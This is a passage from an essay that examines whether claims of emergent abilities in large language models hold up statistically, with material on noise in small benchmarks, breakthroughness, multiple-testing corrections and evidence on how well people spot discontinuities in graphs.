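Some of the tests were also very short. Wei and colleagues count a BIG-Bench task called logical arguments as emergent and note that it has only 32 questions, which may make the scores noisy. At an accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 9 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 35 points wide.

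### Word in Context

In the Word in Context task, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Brown and colleagues reported 49.4 per cent for the largest GPT-3 model with examples in the prompt. They suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. The largest Chinchilla model also failed to beat chance. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the design change that Brown and colleagues had proposed.

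This is good evidence that GPT-3's design did not make the task impossible. The comparison is also fairly clean, because Google trained all three PaLM models on 780 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues call the improvement from 62 to 540 billion parameters a "significant jump" but report no significance test, and there is no PaLM model between the two sizes.

A gradual curve could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest PaLM model scored 65 per cent and that accuracy follows a logistic curve from 50 to 100 per cent, with a slope of 2 per decade of compute. This curve takes 2.2 decades to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total rise. It predicts 53.1 per cent for the 62-billion-parameter model and 50.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. On a test of 600 questions, the standard error near chance is 2 points, so both smaller models would seem to be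 guessing.

A small departure from chance can be misleading. Wei and colleagues mention that GPT-3 scored about 55 per cent on the development set, the questions researchers use while preparing a test. Its advantage over chance disappeared on the separate test set.

### Why researchers do not test

Many cases have too few models for a test. The Chow test for two separate lines leaves n − 4 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of models, so an analyst cannot compute it for Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM. O'Brien and colleagues point out that having few sizes also limits visual inspection, and Ruan and colleagues make the same criticism of the original emergence plots.

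Training more models is expensive. A PaLM model halfway between 62 and 540 billion parameters on the logarithmic axis would have about 183 billion. Training it on the same 780 billion tokens would take about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, 2.7 times the training compute of the largest GPT-3 model. It would add only one point to the curve and would not show how much results vary between runs of the same size. Zhao and colleagues say that scaling studies usually plot a single run at each size, and that training with many random seeds at large scales is prohibitively expensive.

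Lack of access to results for individual questions is probably another obstacle, though there is less evidence for it. Wei and colleagues describe their paper as a survey of existing results, so they worked largely with scores that other groups had published. With only overall scores, an analyst cannot pair the models' answers question by question. But this lack of access does not explain the missing error bars, since the binomial formula needs only the score and the number of questions.

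The definition of emergence encourages people to judge it by eye. Wei and colleagues describe emergence partly by how a scaling curve looks, with scores near chance up to a threshold and well above chance after it. They don't say how near or how far above chance the scores have to be. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) still repeats this description almost word for word.

BIG-Bench has a numerical measure of a curve's shape, called breakthroughness, which Zhao and colleagues also use. It divides the total improvement by the root median square of the changes between neighbouring model sizes. For GPT-3's two-digit addition scores, the total improvement is 98 points and the median change is 3 points, so breakthroughness is about 33. For the smooth logistic fitted to the same scores, with ends at 0 and 100 per cent, it is about 120, because the logistic is almost perfectly flat at the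 bottom. High breakthroughness therefore indicates that most of the improvement happened between a few sizes, which can also be true of a smooth curve.

Researchers also disagree about what a smooth curve should look like. O'Brien and colleagues expect a straight line, and Ruan and colleagues a sigmoid. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues start from the power law for loss, which they call the only widely accepted principle of scaling. The corresponding curve for a task's success rate p is the Gompertz curve derived earlier:

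−ln p = A·S^(−α).

A plot of ln(−ln p) against ln S is then a straight line, and Hu and colleagues use the term "accelerated emergence" only when success grows faster than this line predicts. They note that growth slower than, equal to or faster than the line all looks exponential when the score first becomes noticeable. An ordinary scaling plot is therefore a poor way to tell the three apart.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that −ln p falls as a power law in model size, where p is the probability of success. If each step of a task follows this null, the whole task does not improve faster than the null predicts. The probability of getting every step right is the product of the separate probabilities, so the values of −ln p add up. If the steps improve at different rates, the sum is a mixture of power laws in which the slower ones dominate as the model grows, and overall progress falls behind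 the straight line that a single power law makes on a log-log plot. An analyst who expected accuracy to rise in a straight line might still call the task emergent because its score stays near zero for so long.

Finally, many of the claims are about prediction rather than discontinuity. Wei and colleagues argue that extrapolating from small models would not have revealed the later ability, which can be true even when the curve is smooth. To test this, an analyst would fit a curve to the small models, compute a prediction interval for the large one, and check whether its score falls outside. The result depends on which measure the analyst extrapolates. For six emergent LaMDA tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where accuracy was still close to chance. On three of these tasks, they also saw an "elbow" in the loss at the point of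 emergence. That would be a kink in a continuous measure, but they also identified it by eye.

### Choosing tasks by their shape

Two of the paper's co-authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classified 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fit none of these categories. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be subjective. The two worked together and agreed on every task they called emergent, so their labels can't be used to estimate how often independent raters would disagree.

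Descriptions of at least one task conflict. The two co-authors listed the periodic elements task as smoothly increasing, whereas the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites it as an example of a sharp jump that remains when answers receive partial credit. The two descriptions may be based on different models or metrics, but neither comes with a statistical test.

Even a formal test at the 5 per cent level would produce 10 or 11 false alarms on average if none of the 210 tasks had a break. If a researcher then showed only the eight most striking curves, readers could not tell how many others the researcher had examined. A correction for multiple testing has to count every task examined, including those left out of the figure.

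The Bonferroni correction, described earlier for several possible breakpoints, also works for several tasks. It would require a p-value below 0.05/210, or 0.00024, for each task, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects more real effects. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/210, the next with 0.05/209 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

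For a long list of tasks, it may make more sense to limit the share of reported breaks that are false, as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does. The analyst sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05·k/m, and reports the k tasks with the smallest p-values. Reporting 67 of 210 tasks would require the 67th smallest p-value to be at most 0.016. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the reported breaks would then be false, or about three in a list of 67.

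These tasks are not independent, because the same models were evaluated on all of them. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 first rose above chance in a PaLM model, and there are only three PaLM models. If one of them trained unusually well, scores on many tasks could rise together. A parametric bootstrap can account for this by drawing each training run's effects on all tasks jointly, so that an unusually good run can raise many of the simulated scores.

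None of these corrections helps if the null is wrong, as a straight line usually is for an S-shaped curve.

Later studies can have the same selection problem. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares 12 BIG-Bench tasks with a linear scaling pattern and six with a breakthrough pattern. On the six, performance rises steeply once the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, falls below 8. Some steep rise was to be expected because the researchers had picked these tasks for the shape of their scaling curves. A fairer test would choose the tasks using one model family and look for breaks in another, or in new training runs.

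### When looking is enough

A large enough difference does not need a statistical test. The 72-point rise in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition is far beyond item noise, and run noise would have to be enormous to explain it. The plot is therefore enough to show that the largest model can do something the smaller ones can't, but it cannot show that the curve has a jump. Visual inspection is also not enough when scores are close to chance or the benchmark is short.

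### How well people see jumps

The best evidence on how well people recognise discontinuities comes from economics. *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Korting, Lieberman and colleagues, 2021) used simulated data resembling those in 11 published studies, drawn at random from 110. The outcome jumped at a known cutoff in some data sets and was continuous in others. Participants saw graphs that divided the horizontal axis into bins and showed the average outcome in each bin as a dot. The researchers paid them for correctly judging whether there was a jump at the cutoff.

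Ninety-five of the participants were researchers in economics and related fields who saw graphs with narrow bins. Korting and colleagues compared their answers with the results of four formal tests on the same data, each with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Three of the tests fit straight lines close to the cutoff, and the fourth fits a fifth-degree polynomial on each side of it, which is the form that generated the data.

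| Method | False alarms | Missed jumps, all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts looking at graphs | 7.9 per cent | 33.6 per cent |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6.8 per cent | 26.0 per cent |
| Imbens–Kalyanaraman | 22.6 per cent | 14.5 per cent |
| Calonico–Cattaneo–Titiunik | 13.2 per cent | 21.9 per cent |
| Armstrong–Kolesár | 5.8 per cent | 32.1 per cent |

The experts did about as well as the Armstrong–Kolesár test, which limits how sharply the smooth curve can bend. Two of the other tests missed fewer jumps than the experts but raised more false alarms, although for one of them, the Calonico–Cattaneo–Titiunik test, the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. That test's false alarm rate fell from 13.2 per cent to 7.0 per cent in a larger simulation, so the higher rate may partly reflect the small number of data sets.

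Experts and tests tended to miss the same jumps, but their false alarms were not clearly related. Counting a jump only when both the experts and the Imbens–Kalyanaraman test found one therefore reduced false alarms to 2.6 per cent. The experts were worse than the formal methods at estimating the size of a jump.

The way the researchers drew the graphs had a large effect on the false alarm rate. In experiments with non-experts, the rate was about 5 per cent with narrow bins and 20 to 25 per cent with wide bins, which produce fewer dots. Adding fitted lines on each side of the cutoff raised it to 17.5 per cent in one round but left it at 5.2 per cent in another. Doubling the range of the vertical axis made little difference. Experts also did worse with wide bins, and when asked to predict the non-experts' results, they only partly anticipated the effect of bin width.

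These results are a reason for caution in judging scaling plots by eye, since those plots have even fewer data points, but the 7.9 per cent false alarm rate does not apply to them. Participants knew where to look for a jump, whereas someone reading a scaling curve usually searches the whole axis. The smooth curves in the experiments were also gentle compared with the noise, whose variance was 8 to 690 times that of the curve. On GPT-3's two-digit addition task, by contrast, scores rise by 98 points and the noise is perhaps a few points. The experiments therefore did not test whether people can tell a jump from a steep smooth rise, which is the most common difficulty with scaling curves. Participants also did not see graphs that someone had selected because they seemed to jump.

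Korting and colleagues also used a procedure that could turn visual inspection of scaling curves into a proper test. To check whether their simulated data looked realistic, they hid a graph of the real data among 19 graphs of simulated data and tried to pick it out. They failed for eight of the 11 studies. If the real data came from the same process as the simulations, a viewer would pick the right graph one time in 20, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

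An analyst could simulate 19 sets of scores from a smooth null fitted to the scaling curve, including run noise and item noise, and plot them alongside the real scores. Someone who has never seen the real scores would then pick the plot with the clearest jump. With GPT-3's two-digit addition scores and a logistic null, the real plot would probably be hard to pick out, because most of the simulated ones would rise just as sharply between the same model sizes. This needs no more models than the original plot, but the analyst still has to choose a null and assume a level of run noise.

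### Recent papers

*Emergence* and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, both reviews from 2025, still repeat Wei and colleagues' count of 137 emergent abilities, though they also report the objection that emergence can depend on the metric.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, presents emergent abilities as phase transitions during training. In one example, a study of 34 models, all those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The review reports this improvement as a rise from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), with no interval for either figure.

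Some newer experiments do report statistics. Zhao and colleagues give bootstrap confidence intervals for average accuracy and use the dip test to check for clusters, and Rahbar's study of network layers compares fitted curves by AICc. Neither study tests whether a task score jumps as language models grow. Two examples are too few to show whether fits and intervals have become common in papers that claim emergence.
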